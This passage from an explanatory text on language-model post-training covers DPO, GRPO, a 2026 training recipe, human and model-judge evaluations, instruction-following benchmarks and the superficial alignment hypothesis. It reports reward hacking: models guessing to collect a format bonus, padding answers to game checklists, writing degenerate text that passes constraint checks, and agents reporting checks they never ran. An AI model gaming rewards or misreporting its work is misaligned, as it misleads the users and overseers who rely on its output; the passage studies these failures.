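L = −log σ(β log(π(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x)) − β log(π(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x))),

where y₁ is the answer that the labeler preferred, y₂ is the other one, and π is the model in training. Everything in this expression is a probability that a language model can compute.

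At the start, the two models are identical, both log ratios are 0, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training moves the log ratio of the preferred answer to 5 and that of the other to −5. With β at 0.1, the scaled difference is 1.0, the predicted chance of the labeler's choice is 73%, and the loss is 0.31, the same as for a reward model whose scores differ by 1. Training makes the largest adjustments on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

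In the DPO paper's tests on controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better. Olmo 3's developers later used DPO.

In its basic form, DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, so nobody judges the new mistakes that the model makes as it changes. The model can also still over-optimise, even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality and found that the formula from the 2022 experiments also described DPO and related methods. Quality rose and then fell as the model moved away from its starting point. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

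### Where preference training sits in a 2026 recipe

The leading companies publish little about how they train their models, but a team at Amazon has documented a complete recipe. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, began with GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an openly available base model with 106 billion parameters, and trained it in eight stages:

| Stage | What the model learns from |
|---|---|
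| 1. Supervised fine-tuning | 9 million example conversations and tasks |
| 2. Reasoning | Automatic checks of answers |
| 3. Coding | Automatic checks of programs |
| 4. Instruction following | A checklist for each prompt, scored by code or a judge model |
| 5. General tool use | Code that checks the final state of a simulated service |
| 6. Coding agent | Software tests |
| 7. Web search | A judge model that compares the answer with a known one |
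| 8. RLHF | A learned reward model |

All of InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used a learned reward. Chang and colleagues put the learned reward last, after six stages with rewards that are mostly easier to check. They did this because a learned reward is the easiest to exploit, and a late, short stage gives the model less time to do so. They released the model from step 29 of this stage.

The division of compute between training stages has also changed. Supervised fine-tuning used about 700 times as many examples as InstructGPT's and ran for about 13 days on 512 processors, more compute than any other stage for which the team could calculate it. All the examples came from public datasets, and many were generated by other models.

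Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) replaced PPO in several stages, including the last. GRPO needs no value model. The language model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If 4 of 16 answers pass a test, the average reward is 0.25, so a passing answer has an advantage of 0.75 and a failing one −0.25. The usual version then divides by the group's standard deviation. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, so the team filtered out many prompts that were too easy or too hard.

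Models can also exploit checkable rewards. In the search stage, an early reward included a bonus for putting the final answer in the required format, and the model learned to collect it by guessing without searching. The team removed the bonus and required at least two successful uses of a tool. In the instruction-following stage, checklists with optional items led the model to write long, repetitive answers in an attempt to cover everything. The answers became shorter when the team listed only what an answer had to contain.

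The last stage covered qualities that no program can check, such as whether an answer is clear, concise and harmless. An open 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers, and overly long ones lost points. On Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares answers to difficult user prompts with those of an older GPT-4, the win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1%. On the test's creative writing section, it rose from 38.6% to 53.0%, still below the 60.3% of the official tuned version of the same base model. The other scores the team monitored moved by at most 1.3 points, so the alignment tax was small.

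The prompt set was small partly because the team had rejected other prompts. Training on an unfiltered version of the same set harmed coding and instruction following. Training on HelpSteer3, a more varied set, worsened scientific reasoning, apparently because the reward model could not score its harder requests consistently. The prompts that worked came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations between paid crowdworkers and a model. In this final stage, crowdworkers wrote the requests, one model provided the reward and another judged the result, with no feedback from users on whether the answers had helped them.

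## What the human comparisons of InstructGPT and GPT-4 measured

OpenAI tested InstructGPT much as it had trained it, by asking labelers which answers they preferred. The test prompts came from customers who had no prompts in the training data. Labelers again rated each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7. They also answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer attempted the right task, kept to limits stated in the instruction, contained made-up information or would be inappropriate for a customer assistant.

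Several of the questions concerned harm, including violent content, harmful advice and denigration of protected groups. Earlier in the project, labelers had judged whether an answer was "potentially harmful". Ouyang and colleagues dropped that question because it required labelers to speculate about how the customer would use the text. A toxic paragraph is harmful if a public chatbot produces it, but a developer may need it to train a toxicity filter. Labelers also had to speculate about the customer's use of the text when they judged helpfulness.

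### InstructGPT against GPT-3

Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's in 85 ± 3% of comparisons, and in 71 ± 4% when GPT-3 had a good few-shot prompt. Both models began as the same pretrained network, so the difference comes from OpenAI's tuning. The few-shot comparison is more informative, because GPT-3 without such a prompt often didn't attempt the task. The prompt narrowed InstructGPT's lead, so a few solved examples could do part of what the tuning did.

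For the other comparisons, the researchers measured how often labelers preferred each model's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which was also the baseline for FLAN and T0. From worst to best, the models were GPT-3, few-shot GPT-3, the SFT models and the models trained with PPO. On this measure, an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters beat the original GPT-3, which is about 135 times as large. Labelers compared whole answers, and a modest answer to the request is better than fluent text about something else, so the small model could win even though it can't have stored as many facts.

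The test prompts gave InstructGPT an advantage because customers had written them for earlier InstructGPT models. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results changed little, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. They left few-shot GPT-3 out of this test because customers had already worded these prompts to suit GPT-3.

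Labelers' answers to the yes-or-no questions suggest some reasons why they preferred InstructGPT. It attempted the right task more often than GPT-3, followed explicit limits such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less" more reliably, and sounded more like a customer assistant. On closed tasks, where the answer should draw only on a text in the prompt, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41% of the time. This result is one of the more trustworthy ones because a labeler can check a summary against the original. But summarization, closed question answering and extraction together made up less than 9% of customers' requests, and the figures don't cover open questions, which the model has to answer from memory. Most of the other faults labelers were asked about were too rare on customers' prompts to show a difference between the models.

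### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

For open questions, the researchers used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions from people and models. It is unclear how much InstructGPT improved on GPT-3 in this test. In the paper's introduction, Ouyang and colleagues write that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often, but in the results section they call the improvements "small but significant". The 1.3-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, InstructGPT tended to be truthful and uninformative, while GPT-3 more often stated falsehoods with confidence.

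InstructGPT's toxicity relative to GPT-3 depended on the prompt. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for respectful language. Without that request, the two were about equally toxic, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic. The tuning seems to have made the model better at following instructions to be either respectful or toxic, as one would expect from labelers who put helpfulness first. The SFT baseline was the least toxic model, but labelers liked its answers least in this test, possibly because many were very short or degenerate.

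Ouyang and colleagues found no improvement in bias. They tested it with pairs of sentences that differ in a detail such as the gender of a pronoun, and measured how evenly the model divided its probability between the two. If p is the share that goes to one sentence, the score is the entropy

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

An even split of probability between the two sentences gives 1 bit, the best possible score, and a 90–10 split gives 0.47. InstructGPT scored about the same as GPT-3, and worse when the prompt told it to be respectful. But the score is 0.47 whichever sentence gets the 90%, and the researchers noticed that the instructed models were more certain whether or not they favored the stereotyped sentence. The lower score is therefore weak evidence that they were more prejudiced.

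### Socks and pumpkins

The paper includes two prompts that InstructGPT handled badly. As with the frog story, the researchers chose the prompts but not the outputs.

The first prompt was "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?" InstructGPT replied that there was no clear answer but there were many theories. It claimed that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, while others think it refuels the body after a demanding activity. It concluded that no hard scientific evidence supports these theories and that each person must decide why eating socks matters to them. The reply was fluent and cautious, but InstructGPT never said that people shouldn't eat socks. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training prompts contained few false premises, so the model had little chance to learn to reject them.

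The second prompt asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, because it depended on the cannonball's weight, the pumpkin's material, the distance between them and other factors. It then listed possible outcomes, from knocking the pumpkin over to obliterating it. The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode completely.

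They trace this hedging partly to having told labelers to reward epistemic humility, meaning a readiness to admit uncertainty. Labelers may therefore have ranked hedged answers higher in general, and the reward model would have learned to do the same. A reward model can learn to favor a hedged tone without learning that it suits a medical question but not the question about the pumpkin.

GPT-3's replies were worse. It continued the sock question with a dialogue about the flavor of the awakened mind, and it described pumpkins as strong magnets that pull the cannonball in. A labeler comparing the two models would probably have picked InstructGPT both times, and each choice would have counted towards a figure like the 85%. The preference rate measures which answer was better, but not whether either was good. The comparison was also unlikely to expose too much hedging, because the judges came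 from the workforce that OpenAI had told to reward hedging.

### GPT-4 against GPT-3.5

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a similar comparison in a single footnote. The company took 5,214 prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT or the API and generated one response to each with GPT-4 and one with GPT-3.5. Labelers saw the two responses in random order, without knowing which model had written which. They were told to judge whether a response was what the user would have wanted, given the prompt, and they preferred GPT-4's response on 70.2% of the prompts. With this many prompts, chance would move that figure by only about 1.2 points in either direction.

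Before the test, OpenAI filtered out

- prompts with personally identifiable information
- sexual content, hate speech and other disallowed or sensitive content
- short prompts, such as "Hello, ChatGPT!"
- overly common prompts.

There are good reasons for the filters, such as protecting users' privacy and labelers' peace of mind. But together they leave out the requests on which a model has to decide whether to refuse, so the 70.2% is almost no evidence of whether GPT-4 refused too much or too little. The privacy filter may also have removed many requests that depend on personal details. For example, a tenant's prompt that included her landlord's name and her address would probably not be in the sample.

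OpenAI presented the result as a substantial improvement in following users' intent. The comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from tuning, because GPT-4 also had a much stronger base model. With solved examples in the prompt, the GPT-4 base model scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, the scores were 67.0% and 48.1%. If a labeler preferred GPT-4's working program to GPT-3.5's broken one, the difference may have come from pretraining.

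The InstructGPT comparison used the same base model on both sides and varied only the tuning. An equivalent test for GPT-4 would have compared it with its own base model tuned the way GPT-3.5 was, but OpenAI published no such test. Although this doesn't matter to someone choosing between the two products, who gets the base model and tuning together, it matters when the 70.2% is cited as evidence for RLHF, because the result may also reflect a difference in base models.

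The figure also can't be compared with InstructGPT's 85%, because the two evaluations used different comparison models and different instructions. InstructGPT's labelers were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, while GPT-4's labelers judged what the user would have wanted.

### From preferences to needs

In both comparisons, the judge was someone other than the user, saw one response from each model and never learned what happened next. Suppose a tenant asks for an email telling her landlord that she is moving out, and the labeler prefers GPT-4's warm email to GPT-3.5's stiff one. If neither response mentions the required notice period, she still gives too little notice, but the preference rate is the same as if both had mentioned it.

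How misleading such a rate is depends on what kind of mistakes the judges make. Let q be the share of prompts on which GPT-4's response really served the user better, and a the chance that a labeler recognises the better response. The expected preference rate is

P = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q).

If labelers are right 80% of the time and their mistakes are random, a rate of 70.2% means that GPT-4 was really better on about 84% of prompts. Random mistakes make a real advantage look smaller, but mistakes that labelers share can make it look larger. If most labelers are impressed by length or a confident tone, a model can raise P by writing longer or more confident answers while q stays the same. A larger sample makes P more precise but doesn't reduce shared mistakes.

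Preference rates are good evidence about obvious failures. Labelers can tell when a model writes more requests instead of answering the one it was given, and the user would surely agree with them. The evidence is weaker for errors that take expertise to notice, and weakest for needs that the prompt doesn't mention.

Newer evaluations replace the paid judge with something else or give the judge more to go on:

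| Evaluation | Who or what judges | What the judgment rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable constraints | A program | Whether the text meets stated rules |
| Model judges | Another language model | The request and the answers, often with a checklist |
| Work tasks | Professionals or language models | The assignment, its source files and the finished work |
| Arena votes | The user who wrote the prompt | Two answers side by side |
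| Agent sessions | The user who set the task | The user's approval, complaints and corrections |

### Rules that a program can check

InstructGPT did worse when a prompt combined several requirements, as in "list 10 movies made in the 1930's set in France". IFEval, a 2023 benchmark, tests this ability with 541 prompts that each contain one to three requirements, such as a maximum length or a required keyword. A short program checks each requirement, so scoring requires no guesses about what the user meant and applies the same standard to every model. But IFEval is now too easy to separate the best models. According to LLM Stats (2026), a website that collects scores, the best open-source model had reached 95.0% by June 2026.

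Its main successor is IFBench, in which the American research institute Ai2 added 58 less familiar constraints to prompts from real conversations. For example, a model may have to put a keyword in an exact position or avoid starting consecutive words with the same letter. The results bear little relation to general ability. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026) reported 82.9% for Grok 4.20, 75.9% for GPT-5.5 and between 54.3% and 58.6% for the leading Claude models. Yet Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of a broad index of ability. By November, the best score in Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* ranking had risen only to 83.3%, for Grok 4.3.

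Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis, which compiles both rankings, attributes the slow progress to developers putting most of their training effort into coding and tool use, which rarely improves how well models follow precise instructions.

But a model can also get a high score by giving a worse answer. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) ran leading models on IFBench and had three language models rate from 1 to 10 how well each response answered the underlying request. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 on one request without the added constraint. When the prompt also demanded exactly five numbers, the model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which passed the check in full but scored 2.00 for quality. Models that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers. Some of the gap between Grok and Claude may therefore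 reflect how far each model lets its answers worsen to satisfy a constraint, though the study doesn't settle this.

Yoon and colleagues explain the problem with Bayes' rule. If x is the request, c the constraint and y the response, then

log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x) − log p(c | x).

The last term is the same for every response. The first term measures whether the response meets the constraint, and the second measures how natural the response is given the request alone. The program checks only the first, so a model can do well on IFBench even if its responses score poorly on the second.

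The same gap affects training, because developers use these programs as rewards. When Yoon and colleagues trained small models this way in five set-ups, the share of IFBench prompts with all constraints met rose from 27% to 45% on average, but answer quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0. They then added a bonus for responses about as likely, given the request alone, as the responses the model wrote before training. Constraint satisfaction rose less, to 35%, but quality was 4.6. Rewarding higher likelihood instead didn't work, because the model learned to write long, repetitive text that was easy to predict.

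*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) also tests the content of the answer. Its benchmark asks for a whole document, usually with an outline, and attaches requirements to individual sections. For example, the history section of a document on the Ice Hockey World Championships must trace the event's origins, be in German and contain the word "tournament" at least three times. A program checks the countable rules, and a language model judges whether the required content is present. On documents with outlines, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 and the much smaller GPT-5 nano averaged 0.59. Both scored 0.71 when there was no outline and the requirements applied to the whole document. A ranking of models can therefore depend heavily on how the requests are phrased.

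### Model judges and real work

Many newer evaluations use a language model as the judge because people are slow and expensive. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, professionals compared finished work from models and from human experts in the same field, without knowing who had produced what. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The researchers also trained a model to imitate these judgments. It agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, while the professionals agreed with each other 71% of the time.

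*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of AI's energy use, applied the same approach with three small commercial models as judges. Any two judges agreed on 72–77% of comparisons. The study's main judge agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (72%), but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly range from about 55% to 85%.

These rates are close to the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers, but that doesn't make model judges equal to human ones, because agreement rates don't show what the disagreements are about. Two professionals may disagree because they work differently, and asking more of them would average this out. A model judge that scores well-formatted work higher will do so on every task, and a second judge with similar training may well have the same bias.

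GDPval's tasks are closer to real needs than most test prompts. In one, an audio technician has to draw a stage plan for a touring band. The singers use in-ear monitors but also like to hear themselves through the floor speakers, and the bass player wants a microphone for banter. The assignment also gives the exact labels and numbering for the one-page PDF. A judge can check the work against these details, whereas InstructGPT's labelers often had only a prompt of a sentence or two.

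Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test, with models competing in pairs and language models as judges. It converts the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference d between two ratings gives the expected win rate:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) set human performance at 1,000 and reported a score of 1,818 for Claude Fable 5. Taken literally, the 818-point difference means that the judges, a panel of language models, would prefer the model's work to a human's about 99% of the time. That figure is weak evidence of how often a band's manager would choose the model's stage plan over a technician's.

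In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the scale's reference point, so later ratings aren't comparable with the June figures. In November, Claude Opus 5.5 led the *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranking with 1,866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so the order of the three could easily be different. The ranking also doesn't cover what happened to the work afterwards, such as whether a crew could have set up a stage from the plan.

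### Votes from the people who asked

On Arena, a website for comparing AI models, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site combines the votes into ratings on a scale like the one above. By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had counted 9.24 million votes on 427 text models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1,527 points. The original GPT-4 from March 2023 ranked 307th, and its June 2023 update ranked 318th.

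Differences at the top are small. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the second-placed model by 7 points, which means users would prefer it about 51% of the time. They would prefer it to the model in 15th place about 55% of the time. By comparison, GPT-4's 70.2% preference rate over GPT-3.5 corresponds to a lead of about 149 points, and InstructGPT's 85% over GPT-3 corresponds to about 301.

Arena voters know what they meant by their prompts, while labelers have to guess. If the tenant votes, she can pick the email that suits her landlord. But she can vote before she learns how he reacts, and she may know no more about notice periods than a labeler does. Arena's visitors are also self-selected, like WildChat's users.

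Votes can contain simpler biases too. In 2026, Arena began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons midway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that users in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and that models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat also had an advantage. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the ratings.

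For agents, Arena has moved away from votes between two answers. Arena assigns a model to each session at random and records how the user responds during the work. Random assignment matters because users might otherwise bring their hardest tasks to the models they trust most, which would make those models look worse. The current index, as Arena describes it, uses four measures:

- how often users confirm that a task is done
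- whether they praise or complain about the result
- whether the model handles their corrections well
- how often it makes mistakes on the command line.

The first three come from the person who needed the work, often after that person has used and corrected it several times. They are much better evidence of whether the answer helped than any of the comparisons OpenAI published in 2022 and 2023.

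Such measures can still reward the wrong thing. Until September 2026, Arena's score for corrections counted only how often a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. A model that made ten mistakes and fixed nine would have scored 90%, while one that made no mistakes would have earned no credit. Arena changed the score so that getting a step right the first time also counts.

Users' approval also depends on what they can see. Arena (2026) examined 90,000 agent sessions with 27 models and found that even leading models sometimes produced reports of checks they had not performed. A user who believes such a report may well confirm that the task is done.

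## Whether tuning adds abilities or makes existing ones usable

When OpenAI released InstructGPT in January 2022, it said the training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found difficult to reach with prompts alone. OpenAI argued that tuning could teach the model little that was new, because tuning used less than 2% as much compute and data as pretraining.

A small amount of tuning limits how much a model can learn from it in total, but the model could still learn a particular skill. A more direct test is to give a model the same exam before and after tuning, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

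### GPT-4 before and after tuning

OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams to GPT-4's base model and to the version trained with RLHF. The averages were almost the same, but scores on single exams moved a good deal in both directions. (AP exams are American school exams that can earn university credit.)

| Exam | Base model | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| USNCO, a US chemistry olympiad | 51.7% | 63.3% |
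| GRE Quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| SAT Writing | 90.9% | 84.1% |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7% | 57.8% |
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| Average of all 28 exams | 73.7% | 74.0% |

After tuning, scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15. Many of the changes amount to a handful of questions. The tuned model got seven more of the 60 chemistry olympiad questions right and three fewer of the 44 SAT Writing questions. The models wrote an explanation before each answer, and the wording was partly random, so a second run would have given slightly different scores. Both chemistry scores rose by more than 11 points, which may be more than luck, but OpenAI generally ran each exam only once for its final score.

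Before each question, OpenAI showed the models several solved questions with good explanations, so the base model didn't need tuning to produce an answer in the right form. The tie is good evidence that RLHF added little to what GPT-4 could do on such exams with a helpful prompt. It doesn't show how well the base model would have served a student who typed in a single question.

The exams also had free-response parts, but OpenAI couldn't use them for a fair comparison. It had given GPT-4 those questions as plain requests, sometimes after one sample essay, and it acknowledged that this probably favours a model that follows instructions. A base model might continue an essay question with a second essay question and score zero, even if it could have written the essay. Researchers could make the test fairer by searching for the best prompt for each model, but then the result would depend on how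 hard they searched. So the tie shows only that the models were equally good at choosing answers, not whether tuning improved GPT-4's ability to write them.

Even a base model may have been trained on practice problems. OpenAI included some of the training problems from two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K, in GPT-4's pretraining data. If a developer moves such problems from tuning to pretraining, the same ability will seem to come from a different stage.

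### Truer answers and worse calibration

Tuning did have a large effect on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. GPT-4's base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, while the tuned version did much better. In one example, GPT-4 rejected the proverb that you can't teach an old dog new tricks and correctly chose the answer that you can. It still missed subtler cases. When asked for the surname of an American guitarist called Elvis whose father was an actor, it chose Presley instead of Perkins.

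OpenAI didn't check whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions. If it didn't, the gain fits fairly well with the view that tuning makes existing abilities usable. The pretraining text presumably included both the proverb "you can't teach an old dog new tricks" and plenty of advice on training older dogs. A text predictor gives the proverb high probability because people write it so often, and tuning can shift probability towards the true answer without teaching the model anything new about dogs. This is still a substantial improvement for a user who wants the truth.

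The other change was for the worse. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions and is perfectly calibrated. After tuning, all its answers stay the same, but its confidence rises to 95% on every question:

| | Questions | Confidence | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 60 | 90% | 54 |
| | 40 | 50% | 20 |
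| After tuning | 100 | 95% | 74 |

The model scores 74% on the exam both before and after tuning. But someone who double-checks every answer with a confidence below 80% would catch 20 of the untuned model's 26 mistakes and none of the tuned model's.

OpenAI measured GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU, using the probabilities the model assigned to options A, B, C and D. The base model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, but the match was much weaker after tuning.

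OpenAI didn't explain the change, but the two training objectives may account for it. Suppose that for some type of question, answer A is right 80% of the time and B 20%. The average pretraining loss is lowest, at 0.50, when the model gives A a probability of exactly 80%. At 95%, the loss rises to 0.64, so pretraining penalises overconfidence. Now suppose that preference training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that picks A 80% of the time and B 20% gets an average reward of 0.68, while one that always picks A gets 0.80. The reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, and only the KL penalty limits this.

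Askell and colleagues counted calibration as part of an assistant's honesty, so here tuning damaged one of the qualities that OpenAI was aiming for. The effect on users is less clear, because people who chat with GPT-4 see only its wording, not its probabilities, and the test didn't measure whether an answer sounded suitably doubtful.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In their 2023 LIMA paper, Zhou and colleagues generalized the unlocking view into the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that tuning teaches the model which kinds of format to use with people. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, sort the evidence for the hypothesis into three kinds.

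Instruction tuning needs few examples. Zhou and colleagues found that about 1,000 examples were enough to turn a base model into a strong instruction follower.

Tuning also needs to change few parameters. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, for example, the add-on can be the product of a 4,096-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-4,096 matrix. Together these have 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million in the original.

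The remaining kind of evidence is that a prompt can get a base model to follow instructions without further training. Lin and colleagues (2024) designed such a prompt, much as Askell and colleagues had done with fictional conversations in 2021.

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* reports that base models followed instructions after training on answers alone, without the instructions, or on a single kind of task. They also did so when an adapter made of simple rules replaced ordinary tuning. To explain why so little tuning is needed, the paper proposes that a base model already gives a good answer more probability after the matching instruction than after an unrelated one, but gives even more probability to text that isn't an answer.

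Suppose a tenant asks a base model for an email to her landlord. With made-up numbers, the model might give a certain polite email a probability of 10⁻³⁰ after her request and 10⁻⁴⁵ after a request for a bean recipe, so it already links the email to the right request. But it might give a list of further writing exercises a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, and it will produce that instead. Training the model to write things that look like answers makes the exercises unlikely. The email is then more likely than the recipe, even though the training didn't teach the model which answer belongs to which request.

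Token-level comparisons support the same conclusion. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier work in which researchers gave a base model and its tuned version the same text and compared their choices of the next token. The two models chose the same token at most positions. The differences were mostly stylistic, such as the connecting words between points, and became rarer as the answer went on.

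Critics accept much of this but dispute the conclusion. According to Vergara-Browne and colleagues, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) both reason that if the model already had the knowledge and abilities, scores should level off after a little tuning. On many tasks, scores instead keep rising with more fine-tuning or other post-training (training after the pretraining stage). Developers' practice also supports the critics, since Amazon's team would have had no reason to use nine million examples if 1,000 brought out everything useful.

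Chen and colleagues (2025) raised a different objection. They counted knowledge as superficial if training only a base model's output layer, which turns the network's internal signals into token probabilities, was enough for the model to show it. Training that layer alone didn't produce good results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so they concluded that tuning for reasoning involves more than superficial knowledge.

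The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Both can be right, because 1,000 examples can be enough to produce a decent assistant but not the best possible mathematics score. The original hypothesis leaves "knowledge", "capabilities" and the required level of performance undefined.

### The shortest program for a task

Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace these words with a quantity that researchers can estimate, the length of a computer program. They define a task by the inputs it can contain and how likely each one is, the possible outputs, and a rule for scoring them. In school mathematics, an input might ask how many fruits three apples and two oranges make, and the rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A program's score on the task is its average over all inputs. The complexity of task T at score δ is then

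C(T, δ) = min {length of P : score of P ≥ δ},

where P is any program that uses nothing outside itself and the input. The conditional complexity is

C(T, δ | θ) = min {length of P : score of P with θ ≥ δ},

where θ stands for a model's weights, which the program can use without their counting towards its length.

A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably be very long, since it has to handle English as well as arithmetic. A program that can use a good language model might need only a few lines. The difference between the two lengths is the amount of information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that, given a pretrained model, a short program is enough for many complex and useful tasks.

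No general method can find the shortest program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore wrote many programs, measured their lengths and scores, and kept the ones that no shorter program matched. The true complexity can be lower than these estimates but not higher. The programs are Python scripts, and standard software libraries don't count towards their length. Everything else does, including any examples, prompts or extra weights. Each kind of evidence for the hypothesis supplies a kind of program:

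- a script with a prompt, which it places before each question
- a script with training examples, on which it fine-tunes the model before answering
- a script with the weights of a LoRA add-on, which it attaches to the model.

The researchers used the language model itself to compress the prompts and examples. A token that the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. In Barolo's example from earlier, the word "participants" takes 3.6 bits if the model gave it a probability of 8% and 1 bit if the model gave it 50%. The more probable the model finds an example, the less that example adds to the program's length, which suits the goal of measuring what the model doesn't already have.

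The experiments used SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, mostly as they stood at the end of the first stage of pretraining. For Olmo 3, this was before midtraining, whose data mix included instruction data. Without any help, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. The translation tests used BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale up to 100.

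| Task | Model | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | Olmo 3 32B | 545 bytes | 72.2% |
| | | 151 kilobytes | 78.4% |
| English to French | Olmo 3 7B | No added prompt or training | 22.6 BLEU |
| | | 499 bytes | 34.4 BLEU |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | All three models | Just over 1.25 megabytes | Each model's best |

These amounts of information are tiny compared with the terabytes of text used in pretraining. A 151-kilobyte program is about the size of one photograph.

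Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples among those of medium length, and LoRA weights among the longest. The three kinds of evidence are therefore different ways of searching for the same thing, each useful over a different range of program lengths.

The framework can also explain some of the critics' findings. Once Olmo 3 32B had reached 78.4% on mathematics, much longer programs brought no substantial improvement. Going beyond that score may take far more information, so scores can keep rising with more tuning even though most of the gain takes little information. Training only the output layer, as Chen and colleagues did in their test, produced programs that were both long and inaccurate. The method's failure on GSM8K therefore shows that it is a poor way to adapt a model to mathematics, not that such adaptation takes much information.

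The framework also lowers an earlier estimate of how much information fine-tuning adds. Liu and colleagues (2024) argued that fine-tuning adds little because they could compress the difference between a model and its fine-tuned version to about one bit per parameter. For SmolLM3, that would be 3 billion bits. But the largest dataset in the study was about 30 million bits, and a script can reproduce the fine-tuning from the data, so the difference can't contain much more information than that.

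The reformulation is clearer than the original hypothesis, but it makes the claim hard to refute. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no limit on how long a "short" program can be or how low a "high" score can be, because they saw no principled way to choose one. They also can't measure how much information a model contains about a task, since that would require finding the shortest program that works without any pretrained model. The claim is therefore a matter of degree, and readers can judge from the curve whether a megabyte is a lot.

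The measure also leaves out the work of finding the program, since it counts only the finished program's length. Someone who wants help with a mathematics problem gains nothing from a 545-byte program they don't know. In OpenAI's contest, even researchers had an hour each to find a good prompt for GPT-3.

### What post-training does to the program

Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the measurements on models with random weights, pretrained models and post-trained models to see what each stage of training contributes.

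Pretraining did the most to raise the best achievable score. The best score that any program could get from a randomly initialised Olmo 3 7B was 1.1% on mathematics and 26.6% on instruction following, where a model can satisfy some rules by accident. With the pretrained version, the best scores rose to 67.6% and 68.5%, but they required programs of about 625 kilobytes for mathematics and 3.1 megabytes for instruction following. After post-training, programs larger than about 1.25 kilobytes scored almost no better. Post-training therefore made the program needed for strong performance hundreds or thousands of times shorter.

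The best available account of what "unlocking" means for a user is that the pretrained model could already do the task, but only if the user supplied a few hundred kilobytes of well-chosen extra material. Post-training puts most of that material into the weights, so a plain request is nearly enough.

Unlocking isn't the whole story, though. On SmolLM3, the best score rose as well:

| Task | Best score before post-training | Best score after |
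|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 58.4% | 82.8% |
| Instruction following | 49.6% | 70.5% |

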